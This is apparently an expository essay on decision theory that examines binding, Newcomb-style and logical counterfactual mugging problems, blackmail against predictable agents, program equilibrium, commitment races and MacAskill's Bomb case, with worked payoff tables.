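In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne accept that agents who can bind themselves often do better, but deny that this counts against standard theories. Soares and Fallenstein list their work among the forerunners of policy selection, though its conclusion is nearly the opposite. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) includes their case of Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole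 apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its fraction of the apple. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10.

Eve treats each decision as independent of the others. One piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so whatever she does about the others, taking this one makes her better off by its size. She reasons this way about every piece, so she takes them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9, although she would have had 0 by refusing everything. If she could bind herself to take only the first ten pieces, she would end with 0.999.

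Arntzenius and colleagues reject the view that each choice is rational but the sequence is not. They argue that people face decisions one at a time, and a rule about sequences "would have no motivational force" at any of them. In their view, Eve's reasoning is sound, but she lacks a useful ability, much as a rational person might lack a parachute.

Meacham draws a general rule from this, the Binding Principle. It says that if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents that can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. A CDT agent able to bind itself before the forecast would have taken one box in Newcomb's problem, so the poverty of a CDT agent that can't could be attributed to that inability. The same reasoning would apply to the hitchhiker and the timed Prisoner's Dilemma. Meacham notes that the principle also bears on whether decision theories need to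 recommend themselves at all.

Stated so broadly, the principle even excuses a rule that maximises expected utility for agents who can bind themselves and minimises it for those who can't. Meacham, crediting the point to Elga, suggests limiting the principle to rules that depend only on the agent's beliefs, utilities and options. He still rejects the principle, comparing it with an earlier attempt to excuse theories that give bad results only for agents who can't leave a choice to chance. He thinks both fail for similar reasons. The comparison seems fair. An agent without a coin or a binding device still has to choose, and bad advice to that agent is still a fault in the theory, even if a better-equipped agent wouldn't have needed the advice.

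Part of the disagreement is over what "bind" means. Meacham distinguishes having an extra option, such as signing an enforceable contract, from having the resolve to do whatever one planned. Arntzenius and colleagues need the first meaning. Resolve alone would not help an agent that always follows a standard theory, because the theory requires it to depart from the plan when it acts. Policy selection in effect makes resolve part of the theory.

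Satan's Apple is also a problem for policy selection because no policy is best. Taking eleven pieces beats taking ten, and taking twelve beats taking eleven. Meacham handles such cases by letting an agent choose any option close enough to the upper limit. A theory that ranks policies needs some rule of this kind.

Schwarz separates the two questions similarly. An engineer may well be wise to build an agent that keeps its bargains, but what the agent should do now, given what it wants and can still affect, is a different question. On this view, an agent's wish to bind itself is evidence about its circumstances and doesn't count against its decision theory. The position is consistent, but anyone who holds it has given up the requirement that an agent keep to its earlier plans, so they can't use that requirement to favour CDT over a rival that turns out to be unstable.

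### Insurance on a forecast

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Arif Ahmed extends the causal dominance principle from single acts to sequences of choices. CDT violates the extended principle in Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance case, as Schwarz presents it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*.

The transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if a very reliable predictor forecast one-boxing, and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before the opaque box is opened, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

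| Sequence of choices | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A CDT agent first considers the bet. It trusts the predictor, so it will bet that she was right. Given that bet, it takes one box if it thinks she forecast one-boxing, to get $125 rather than $25, and two boxes if it thinks she forecast two-boxing, to get $25 rather than −$75. It therefore follows the first or the third sequence. But whatever she forecast, the fourth sequence pays $50 more than the first, and the second pays $50 more than the third.

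Schwarz answers that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its future choices like those of another person. Two players who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma could have done better together, but neither could have brought that about alone. The rule for single acts requires an agent to choose the best option available now, which does not support the rule for sequences.

The second violation is more serious than the first. In the first, the agent does better by breaking the rule. An agent that follows the first sequence nearly always gets $125, while one that actually followed the fourth would nearly always get −$25, because the predictor would foresee that it takes the second box. In the second violation, the agent follows the third sequence and gets $25 for certain, when the second sequence would have paid $75 for certain, and the predictor's presence doesn't justify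 that loss. An agent using Schwarz's version of CDT avoids the loss by choosing the best of the stable options, which is to take one box and bet "right".

Schwarz calculates that if the agent could settle both choices at once, no single sequence would be stable, because whichever one it leaned towards, another would look better. If the predictor can see that the agent is undecided but not what it will choose, the agent ends up evenly torn between the second and fourth sequences, with an expected payoff of $75. That is $50 less than it would expect without control over both choices. Schwarz accepts that what an agent would plan can differ from what it would do, and he doubts that this is a flaw.

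### When the coin is a fact of arithmetic

Policy selection relies on a moment before the agent knows how the coin landed, and it is much less clear what that moment is when a mathematical fact replaces the coin. In logical counterfactual mugging, the predictor uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is even, she asks for $100. If it is odd, she pays $10,000 if she predicts that the agent would have paid had it been even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each case a probability of one half, so a policy of paying again has an expected value of $4,950.

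The test is fair only if she didn't pick the digit because she knew it was even. To avoid this, she could let the agent name a random position before she explains the game. But even if the agent thought it 98% likely that she had chosen an even digit on purpose, the expected value of paying, judged in advance, would still be slightly positive.

Now the agent does the calculation and finds that the digit is even. Unlike a real coin, which might have landed tails, the digit could not have been odd, so the reward for paying lies in a case the agent now knows is impossible. Whether a UDT agent pays depends on the function M, which assigns its probabilities to the ways the world might run. The agent pays if M still gives the two cases equal weight, and refuses if M includes the result of the calculation.

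The predictor's task is harder when the problem depends on whether a digit is even or odd than when it depends on a real coin. With a coin, she can run the agent's program with the input "heads" and watch what it does. But if the digit is odd, she has to forecast what the agent would do on finding it even. She can tell the program that the digit is even, but a capable program will check and find that this is false. She would then have to alter the calculation inside the program, and nobody has a principled way to decide which steps to alter. A tester therefore has to specify how the predictor makes the forecast, because versions of the problem that differ on this may give different answers.

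### Agent Simulates Predictor

The second test is Newcomb's problem with a predictor who has less computing power than the agent. Unlike the first test, it doesn't require impossible digits. The agent can run the predictor's program. The predictor can't run the agent's, but she can reason about it well enough to forecast what the agent does.

1. The agent works out her forecast before choosing.
2. If she forecast one-boxing, the agent is certain that box B is full. Taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more, so it takes both.
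3. If she forecast two-boxing, the agent is certain that box B is empty, and takes both.
4. The agent therefore takes both boxes whatever the forecast is. She can work this out from its program without running it.
5. She leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

A less powerful agent that accounts for logical dependence can't work out the forecast. It treats the forecast as dependent on its choice, takes one box, and gets $1,000,000. The stronger agent gets $999,000 less because it thinks more, and beforehand it would pay nearly that much to have its extra computing power removed.

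Looking into a transparent box would do the same damage, but policy selection prevents it in that case because the agent can choose its response to a full box before it looks. Here the agent learns the forecast by thinking, and a policy that maps only observations to acts doesn't specify how to respond to the results of thought. The remedy is to extend the policy to cover those results and have the agent rank its responses to the forecast before calculating it.

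| If the forecast is one-boxing | If the forecast is two-boxing | Forecasts that would be right | Payoff if the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| take one box | take one box | one-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| take both | take both | two-boxing | $1,000 |
| take one box | take both | either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| take both | take one box | neither | none |

An agent that adopts the first row before doing the calculation gets the million. It can then simulate the predictor as much as it likes without harm.

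### Choosing before learning logical facts

We can't generalise this by requiring the agent to choose its policy before it learns any logical facts, because it needs some of them to rank policies at all. An agent that knew no mathematics couldn't calculate that paying the mugger is worth $4,950, or compare that figure with zero. Ordinary evidence doesn't raise this problem, since we can at least describe an agent that has a prior but hasn't yet observed anything. The theory has no rule for which logical facts the agent should know when it chooses its policy.

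The agent's decision depends on which state of knowledge it starts from. If it starts from one in which it knows the trillionth digit, it refuses to pay. If it starts from a very early one, it may be unsure of things that are obvious to us. Suppose a predictor asks for $100 because 7 is odd, and says that she would have paid $10,000 had it been even. Few people would pay, but an agent that had only just learned to count might have thought odd and even equally likely. A logical inductor's beliefs improve day by day, which provides a series of possible starting points but no rule for choosing among them. Its early beliefs can be wildly wrong, and its late ones include the facts that the agent was supposed to choose without knowing.

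An argument against requiring this kind of updatelessness starts from here. Information usually helps an agent, but it can also cost the agent the advantages of having committed itself in ignorance. An agent that is updateless about logic must judge, from what it knows at the start, which discoveries to let its acts depend on. If it judges badly, it is stuck with the result. No general rule tells it where to draw the line, because the right place depends on problems it hasn't met yet. (When several such agents deal with each other, each may hurry to commit itself before it has thought much. These are known as commitment races.)

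Defenders of updatelessness argue that an updateless agent needn't be afraid to learn, because learning a fact doesn't oblige it to act on that fact. It responds to information by doing what its earlier self would have wanted it to do on receiving that information. Suppose it expects to meet either the mugger or a quizmaster who pays $1,000 for the parity of the same digit.

| Policy | If it meets the mugger | If it meets the quizmaster |
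|---|---|---|
| Never use the digit | $4,950 | $500 |
| Always use the digit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Use it only in the quiz | $4,950 | $1,000 |

The third policy gives up nothing, so the reply is right that an updateless agent need not avoid information, and it holds for any set of problems the agent can list in advance. But it doesn't answer the rest of the argument, because a real agent can't list every situation in which a mathematical fact might matter. Soares and Fallenstein assume that somebody has specified the possible observations. For calculations, that list would have to cover every result the agent might ever reach.

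### Whether a later self should trust the plan

Suppose an agent plans early on to pay a mugger, after roughly estimating that her reward formula comes to $10,000. Its later self calculates the formula exactly and gets $40. With that figure, the expected value of paying, judged in advance, is 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 100 = −$30. If the early self made payment conditional on the exact result, there is no conflict, and the later self refuses as planned. If it didn't, the plan is still to pay.

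Almost everyone would want the later self to depart from such a plan. But then we need to explain why it should keep to the plan when it discovers that the digit is even, since in both cases it has worked out a fact of arithmetic that the earlier self didn't know. We are inclined to say that the sum corrects a mistake in the evaluation of the plan, while the digit only tells the agent which of the foreseen cases it is in. That distinction is sensible in this example, but there is no formal test for drawing it in general, because in each case the later self has merely proved something.

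The problem hardly arises for physical coins. An ideal agent with a prior over every observation has already decided how to respond to each one, so no observation can reveal something it overlooked. But an agent that was ignorant of logical facts when it made its plan may have overlooked a great deal, and the plan can't be relied on to correct the omissions. If the agent judges each proposed change by its original beliefs, it will tend to reject changes whose merits it couldn't recognise when it made the plan.

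An agent can therefore achieve reflective stability just by being stubborn. If it commits permanently to the first plan it thinks of, it will never give up anything to bind itself and never replace its decision theory. A tester should require both stability and some standard for what the agent eventually learns, and should expect that meeting one will make the other harder to meet.

One compromise is to be updateless about observations but update freely on calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It pays the hitchhiker's driver and the mugger who uses a real coin. It refuses to pay the mugger who uses a digit of π, and it loses in Agent Simulates Predictor, unless it foresees these situations and can bind itself beforehand, perhaps by building another agent to act for it. Its supporters accept these losses because they think logical muggings are probably rare. The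 compromise also needs a clear boundary between observing and calculating. An agent that reads the trillionth digit on a calculator's display has made an observation, so it would have to pay the $100. It would be odd if an agent that worked out the same digit internally did not have to pay, since both have learned the same thing.

Another answer avoids updatelessness by extending Demski's repair of Transparent Newcomb. An agent that sees heads may exist only in the predictor's forecast, in which case the real coin landed tails. If the agent gives this a probability of one half and cares about its real counterpart, paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100, the familiar $4,950. This justifies paying without asking the agent to act for the sake of a world that doesn't exist. The argument works only if the predictor forecasts by running something detailed enough that the agent is unsure whether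 it is inside. If she is right 60% of the time because she has studied the agent's habits, the agent has no such doubt, although a policy of paying would still be worth $950 more than refusing before the coin is tossed.

The same idea extends to the digit of π, since the agent might be a forecast whose calculation has been tampered with. It should pay if it thinks this is more than about 1% likely, because 1% of $10,000 is the $100 at stake. An agent that can check its arithmetic in many independent ways may push the probability below that, and will then refuse unless it gives weight to a case it knows to be impossible. Whether it should give that case weight depends on what it cares about or takes to be real, which reflective stability alone can't settle.

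## Testing its dealings with other agents that predict it

Most of the predictors discussed so far follow the same fixed rule with every agent. People and programs with their own aims may instead adapt their behaviour to the agent, for example by demanding money only because they expect the agent to pay. Three requirements concern such dealings: an agent should cooperate with others who would cooperate in return, give nobody a reason to threaten it, and not lose out because it predicts others well.

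### Counterfactual Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein test the requirement about threats with a case they call Counterfactual Blackmail. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher has its source code and can predict perfectly what it will do. She has written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by wiring her $100 million before the day is over. She is cautious, so she releases it only if she is quite sure the agent will pay.

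Once the virus is out, a CDT agent compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million, and pays. An EDT agent also pays, because it already knows about the release. The researcher releases the virus only because she foresees that the agent will pay.

| Policy | What the researcher does | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if threatened | releases the virus | $100 million |
| Refuse if threatened | nothing | nothing |

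An agent that ranks policies before it observes anything will therefore refuse. Her forecast doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose she misjudges the agent with probability e, whichever policy it has. On average, refusing then costs $150e million and paying costs $100(1 − e) million, so refusing is better when e is below 40%.

If she releases the virus without considering how the agent will respond, paying is the better policy because it saves $50 million. A theory under which the agent refuses every threat would get this version wrong. The test is whether the agent refuses when the threat depends on a forecast that it will pay.

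### Retro Blackmail

An agent that can rewrite itself might be expected to fix this weakness. Retro Blackmail, also by Soares and Fallenstein, shows that a CDT agent may decline to. The virus and the sums are the same, but events now run as follows:

1. The researcher gets hold of the agent's original code.
2. The agent, which knows this, may rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay.
3. The researcher works out from the original code whether the agent will have rewritten itself, and releases the virus only if she is confident of payment.

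She makes her forecast by, in effect, considering a copy of the agent facing the choice in step 2. The CDT agent sees four possibilities.

| | Agent rewrites itself | Agent stays as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Copy rewrites itself | no virus, loses nothing | no virus, loses nothing |
| Copy stays as it is | virus, refuses, loses $150 million | virus, pays, loses $100 million |

The agent can't causally affect the copy's choice, so it treats that choice as fixed. Rewriting itself then never helps and may cost an extra $50 million. If r is the probability it assigns to the copy staying as it is, it would pay up to $50r million to avoid the change. Soares and Fallenstein note that r could consistently be 1, in which case the agent would pay $49 million to avoid the one change that would protect it. Since the copy runs the same code, both refuse to change, and the researcher collects her $100 million.

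As in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, ranking policies is not enough. A CDT agent that ranks policies refuses to pay in Counterfactual Blackmail but still pays here, because it ignores the logical dependence between its choice and the copy's. Proof-based UDT accounts for this dependence. It first looks for a policy that provably loses nothing. It finds no such proof for paying but finds one for refusing, so it refuses.

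A causal decision theorist might object that few agents will ever meet such a researcher. That may be true of people, but anyone who has an artificial agent's original code could attempt this, however long ago they obtained it.

### Telling a threat from an offer

The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker also asks for money and leaves the agent to something terrible if she expects it not to pay. Yet an agent should pay the driver and refuse the researcher. If the researcher were certain of a refusal, she would do nothing, which is better for the agent than paying, whereas the driver would leave the agent in the desert, which is much worse than paying.

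This suggests defining a proposal as a threat if the agent would do better if the other party were certain it would refuse than it does by accepting, and as an ordinary offer if it would do worse. An agent that ranks policies doesn't need the definition, because it already compares these two outcomes. But it needs to know how the other party's behaviour depends on its policy, which can be hard to find out.

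Suppose a neighbour says that she will build a high wall unless the agent pays her $1,000, and that the wall would spoil a view worth $5,000 to the agent. If she wants the wall for privacy and would build it unless paid, paying leaves the agent $4,000 better off. If she has no use for a wall and mentions it only because she expects payment, an agent she knows will refuse keeps both the view and the money. Because she might use the same words in both cases, the test problem is incomplete unless it specifies what she would do if she expected a refusal.

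The neighbour can also make a threat look like an offer. She might first sign a contract with a builder that lets her cancel only if the agent pays. She will then build the wall if the agent refuses, so paying seems best. But if she signed only because she predicted that the agent would then pay, a policy of refusing even after she had signed would have kept her from signing. Whether the agent should pay depends on how early a point it evaluates its policy from, and on which of them settled on a policy in response to the other.

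### Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

An agent that wants cooperation has to let the other party foresee its choice. The clearest case is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program that reads the other's code and then cooperates or defects. The payoffs are the same as in the game between twins (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the other). A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

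One such program cooperates if the other program is identical, character for character, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2. Anyone who submits a different program against it faces defection and gets at most 1. But if one programmer adds a blank line or writes the same program in another language, both programs defect. The programs also can't simply run each other, because neither would finish.

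Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an essay that defends theories of FDT's type, mentions agents that cooperate with you only if they can prove that you cooperate with them. Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues published a paper on this kind of cooperation in 2014. Suppose different people write programs A and B in different ways, but both programs follow this rule. Each searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the other will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The rule looks circular because each program's choice depends on the other's, but Löb's theorem resolves the circularity. Let S be the statement "A and B both cooperate".

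1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. A then finds a proof that B cooperates, so A cooperates.
3. B likewise finds a proof that A cooperates, so B cooperates.
4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. PA can carry out this reasoning from the two programs' code.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. Both programs find their proofs, and both cooperate.

In the five-and-ten problem, the same theorem supports a false belief about an option the agent refuses, whereas here it supports a true belief about what both programs do.

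Another program can't exploit one that follows this rule, as long as PA proves only truths. The rule-follower cooperates only if PA proves that the other program will cooperate, so the other program never gets 3. The most it can get is 2, which is why two rule-followers form a program equilibrium. But the rule isn't optimal against every program. Against one that always cooperates, the rule-follower gets 2, when it could have gotten 3 by defecting.

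This kind of cooperation depends on strong assumptions. Each program has to read the code that the other will actually run and search long enough to find the proof. The other's cooperation also has to be provable. A program that chooses by weighing probabilities or learning from experience might cooperate every time even if there is no proof that it will. The other program would then defect against it, and it would get 0.

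That complicates the fairness condition that two procedures that return the same acts should get the same payoff. Here one reliable cooperator gets 2 and another gets 0 because only the first is easy to reason about. Arbital describes a wider class of fair problems, in which payoffs may depend on what others can prove about an agent. A stricter tester could reject the problem, but it seems better to keep it and report separately whether a candidate cooperates and whether others can verify that it will, since a candidate can pass either test and fail the other.

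A tester should also say which choice is under test. A CDT agent choosing a program to submit has a good causal reason to submit a proof-seeking cooperator, because the other program will read it. A CDT agent defects if it is itself the program and the other program has already read its code.

### Slepnev's number game

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious fair outcome. Bargaining is harder because the players can split the gains in many ways. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither receives anything.

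A person plays against an agent that follows UDT and can simulate her completely. She knows little about UDT except that it predicts very well, so she reasons that the agent will foresee whatever number she writes and adapt to it. She writes 9. The agent foresees this, works out that writing 1 pays $1 and writing anything higher pays nothing, and writes 1. She gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even though the agent is the stronger reasoner.

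Given that she writes 9, the agent could not have done better, so anyone who judges single acts will find no fault with it. Soares and Fallenstein still find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent. The same flaw appears in Agent Simulates Predictor, and the same remedy might work here. The agent would choose its response to every possible number before working out which one she will write.

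Suppose the agent resolves to write 5 whatever she does. If she understands this, she writes 5 too, and the agent gets $5. If she doesn't, she writes 9 and both get nothing. Let s be the probability that she understands. Standing firm is worth 5s and giving way is worth 1, so standing firm is better if s is above 20%. The right policy therefore depends on what she can work out about the agent. Predicting her number well won't help the agent if she can't, or won't, consider how it would respond.

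### Commitment races

The remedy works less well when both players use it. Suppose two equally capable players face each other in Slepnev's game. Each can either commit to writing 9 before thinking about the other, or look first and respond. If we assume that two players who both look first settle on 5 each, the payoffs are

| | Other commits to 9 | Other looks first |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to 9 | 0 | 9 |
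| Look first | 1 | 5 |

If the other player commits with probability c, committing earns an average of 9(1 − c) dollars and looking first earns 5 − 4c dollars. These are equal when c is 0.8. If both players commit with that probability, they both commit 64% of the time and get nothing. Each averages $1.80, instead of the $5 they would each get if both looked first.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) discusses this pressure to commit early. It considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone created their present options by behaving badly. Such agents give in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse for them, and make threats if they expect others to give in. Whoever commits first can therefore control the rest. The paper's example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering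 wheel wins, unless both do it.

Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent can give way today to a commitment that it predicts another agent will make tomorrow. Adopting an updateless theory is like making many commitments at once, so an agent has an incentive to adopt one early, before it has thought carefully about what the commitments should be.

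Kokotajlo's essay *The Commitment Races problem* argues that even sensible agents can make disastrous commitments, because the race to commit pushes them to decide before they know enough to foresee the disaster. In his example, two artificial agents each resolve to punish bullying severely, but one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

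The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two standard ways to define a fair split, and they can differ a good deal. Suppose A and B must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, and B has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives $50 to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is $100 for A and $50 for B. A then gets $66.67 and B gets $33.33, two-thirds of their maximums. If each agent favours the solution that suits it better, they claim $116.67 between them, and each can reasonably argue that the other is being greedy.

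An agent can reduce the damage by resisting only as much as it needs to. If A demands $66.67, B could accept with a probability of 74%. A then expects $49.33, slightly less than the $50 it would get from an even split, so the demand gains it nothing. If A makes the demand anyway, B still gets $24.67 on average instead of nothing. Both agents lose less when they disagree, but this policy deters A only if A foresees B's response, and an agent that has already committed itself may not check how B will respond.

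Nobody seems to have a general solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) proposed that an agent could resist another agent's influence by committing before simulating it. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The remaining claim is that the scheme might prevent a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into a disaster. Greater intelligence won't necessarily help, because more capable agents can find better ways to secure a larger share as well as better ways to coordinate.

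A tester can't require a policy to do well against every bargainer. It is more reasonable to test a candidate policy against a copy of itself, a rival that has already committed, and a rival that adapts, and to report how much the candidate gets and how often both sides end up with nothing.

### What learning agents settle on

Learning from experience still leaves many outcomes possible. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for BRIAs, their agents that learn by testing hypotheses. When BRIAs play a game against each other repeatedly, they can converge to any pattern of play that is individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least what it could guarantee alone. The pattern can include coordinated moves, as if both players saw the same dice roll.

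In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player can guarantee 1 by always defecting. The theorem therefore allows all of the following, among many others.

| Pattern of play | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Both cooperate in one round in ten and otherwise both defect | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Both cooperate in 60% of rounds; in the rest only A defects | 2.4 | 1.2 |

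The first row is surprising because these agents try only to maximise the reward in the current round, whereas in ordinary folk theorems the threat of later punishment sustains cooperation. The agents can keep cooperating because the theory considers what defecting earns only when an agent tests it. If both agents test the hypothesis "defect and get 3" in the same rounds, each test earns 1 and the hypothesis keeps failing. If A tests it while B is cooperating, the hypothesis succeeds and cooperation is harder to sustain.

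Oesterheld and colleagues call BRIAs a promising model for studying cooperation in one-shot dilemmas. That is fair, since the criterion makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two BRIAs that get 1.1 each meet the criterion as fully as two that get 2 each. Somebody who requires cooperation will have to add a condition for choosing among the outcomes.

### A few defectors among many cooperators

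An agent may also be unable to tell who would reciprocate. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists one such case among the unsolved problems his own approach raises. In this case, most agents in a population follow UDT or its relative, timeless decision theory. A few follow CDT, and nobody knows which ones. When the agents pair up at random for a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the CDT agents do better.

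Dai gives no figures, but the payoffs used above show the effect. Let u be the share of UDT agents, who all run the same program and so make the same choice. If they cooperate, each gets 2 from another UDT agent and 0 from a CDT agent, an average of 2u. If they defect, everyone gets 1. So they cooperate when u is above one half. A CDT agent then gets 3 from each UDT agent and 1 from each CDT agent, an average of 1 + 2u.

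| Share of UDT agents | What UDT agents do | UDT average | CDT average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | cooperate | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 60% | cooperate | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 40% | defect | 1 | 1 |

As long as the UDT agents cooperate, the CDT agents always score exactly 1 point more than they do. But the UDT agents can't gain by defecting, because their choices are linked. They make up 95% of the population, and if they all switched to defecting, their average would fall from 1.9 to 1.

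Whether UDT has failed depends on which agents the tester replaces. If the tester replaces one UDT agent with a CDT agent and treats the others as a fixed part of the environment, like the copy of Fiona in Yudkowsky and Soares's game, the average payoff in that agent's position rises from 1.9 to 2.9. The problem is fair because payoffs depend only on acts, so UDT fails the requirement to do as well as any rival in a fair problem. If the tester replaces every UDT agent with a CDT agent, the average falls to 1. A designer whose program will run in many places should probably care more about the second comparison, while someone choosing for a single agent that nobody resembles or predicts should care about the first.

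### An evolutionary experiment

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated a population in which agents can partly recognise one another. The undetected defectors did not spread, although their advantage suggests that they would if successful agents multiplied.

The main simulation starts with 10,000 agents, divided equally among FDT agents, agents that always cooperate, and agents that always defect. The defectors stand in for CDT agents. Each agent scores 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 10 and the other scores 1. Before playing, each agent receives a signal of its opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. In each generation, the agents play 100 rounds against random opponents. The program then copies 1% of the agents and removes 1%, with higher scorers more likely to be copied and lower scorers more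 likely to be removed. It also assigns a random type to 0.1%.

An FDT agent cooperates if the signal identifies its opponent as another FDT agent, and otherwise defects. Topper's calculations for the first generation give these average payoffs:

| Opponent | FDT agent | Defector | Cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 3.85 | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperator | 9.85 | 10 | 7 |
| FDT agent | 6.7 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
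| All three equally | 6.8 | 6.1 | 3.1 |

FDT agents did slightly worse than defectors against the other two types, because they sometimes cooperated by mistake. They made up for this when they met each other, so they took over the population. They also did well in six runs with random payoffs. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, they always defected and spread no faster than the defectors. They began to win when its accuracy reached about 65%. They could also overcome a large initial majority of defectors, but only with mutation. Without it, the ratio stayed at about nine to one.

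Topper simulated two other games. In Transparent Newcomb with a 99% accurate predictor, FDT agents quickly displaced CDT agents. In the other game, players choose a number from 0 to 100 and try to get close to two-thirds of the average choice. The simulated CDT agents leave other CDT agents out of their estimate of the average, while FDT agents include everyone. In the first round, CDT agents therefore choose 23.68 and FDT agents choose 21.05, which is exactly right. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. We can learn little about CDT from this result, because an agent can estimate what others like it will choose without believing that it influences them. Topper acknowledges that these CDT agents reason rather shallowly.

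A simulation like this can show which dispositions spread under given payoffs and a given ability to recognise others, but not that they are rational, since a causal decision theorist already accepts that one-boxers and cooperators often prosper. The Prisoner's Dilemma result also doesn't depend on the reasoning behind FDT, because a simple program that cooperated on the same signal, without calculating anything, would have earned the same payoff.

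The result depends on signals that nobody can fake. Suppose a mutant always defects but sends the signals of an FDT agent. FDT agents would cooperate with it 90% of the time, so it would average 9.4 against them, while they average only 6.7 against each other. The mutant would spread much as Dai's undetected CDT agents would. The two models are therefore compatible, because they make different assumptions about whether agents can recognise one another.

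Topper also points out that the simulated FDT agents defect whenever the signal indicates that their opponent doesn't follow FDT, even when every agent in the population does and they know the signal must be wrong. They do this because they choose a response to each signal separately. Ranking whole policies would correct the fault but also expose them to defectors. In a population with 99% FDT agents and 1% defectors, the FDT agents' best shared policy is to ignore the signal and always cooperate, which earns them 6.94 on average instead of 6.67. The defectors' average would then rise from 4.30 to 9.94, so they would begin to spread again.

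## Requirements that conflict, and what can be given up

When a candidate theory fails a test, the problem may be the list of requirements. Some requirements seem reasonable individually, but a theory that meets one must fail another. The sharpest conflict is between choosing the option that looks best at the time of the decision and following the policy that looked best in advance.

### The Bomb case

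MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) illustrates this conflict. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right costs $100. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right. If she predicted Left, she put no bomb there. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and she wrote in a note that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and nobody will ever predict it again, so it can't benefit later from a reputation for refusing to pay.

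CDT and EDT agents take Right. An FDT agent reasons that if its decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" too, and there would be no bomb. It therefore takes Left and burns. MacAskill objects that this violates his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest utility.

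We now compare policies before the prediction. We value the agent's life at $1,000,000, as in Parfit's hitchhiker, and assume that the agent takes Left whenever Left is empty.

| What the agent does if it sees a bomb | If the prediction is right | If the prediction is wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| take Left | no bomb, pays nothing | bomb, dies | a billionth of a billionth of a dollar |
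| take Right | bomb, pays $100 | no bomb, pays nothing | just under $100 |

Taking Right is the better policy only if the agent's life is worth more than $100 trillion trillion. An agent that obeys Guaranteed Payoffs will take Right when it sees the bomb, so before the prediction it would pay nearly $100 for a device that forced it to take Left. A theory therefore cannot both respect the principle and never give the agent a reason to bind itself, however well it handles logical counterfactuals.

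UDT and CDT disagree here only if the simulated agent sees a bomb. As a reader comments below MacAskill's essay, the description doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty Left box, it takes Left, and the predictor leaves the box empty. An agent that then finds a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake. Taking Right in that case doesn't affect the prediction, so UDT recommends Right, as CDT does.

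The better policy also depends on the predictor's error rate. If a life is worth $1,000,000, the two policies cost the same when the predictor is wrong about once in 10,000 cases. If she is wrong 1% of the time, taking Left costs $10,000 on average and taking Right costs $99, so taking Right is the better policy.

### The argument over Bomb

Demski, commenting on MacAskill's essay, compares the objection to complaining about a good gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. The odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent that would take Left does better than an agent that would take Right. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) points out that an agent that would take Left almost never faces the bomb. Demski scores agents on everything that can happen to them in a problem, so he thinks a story that begins with the agent facing the bomb leaves out nearly all cases.

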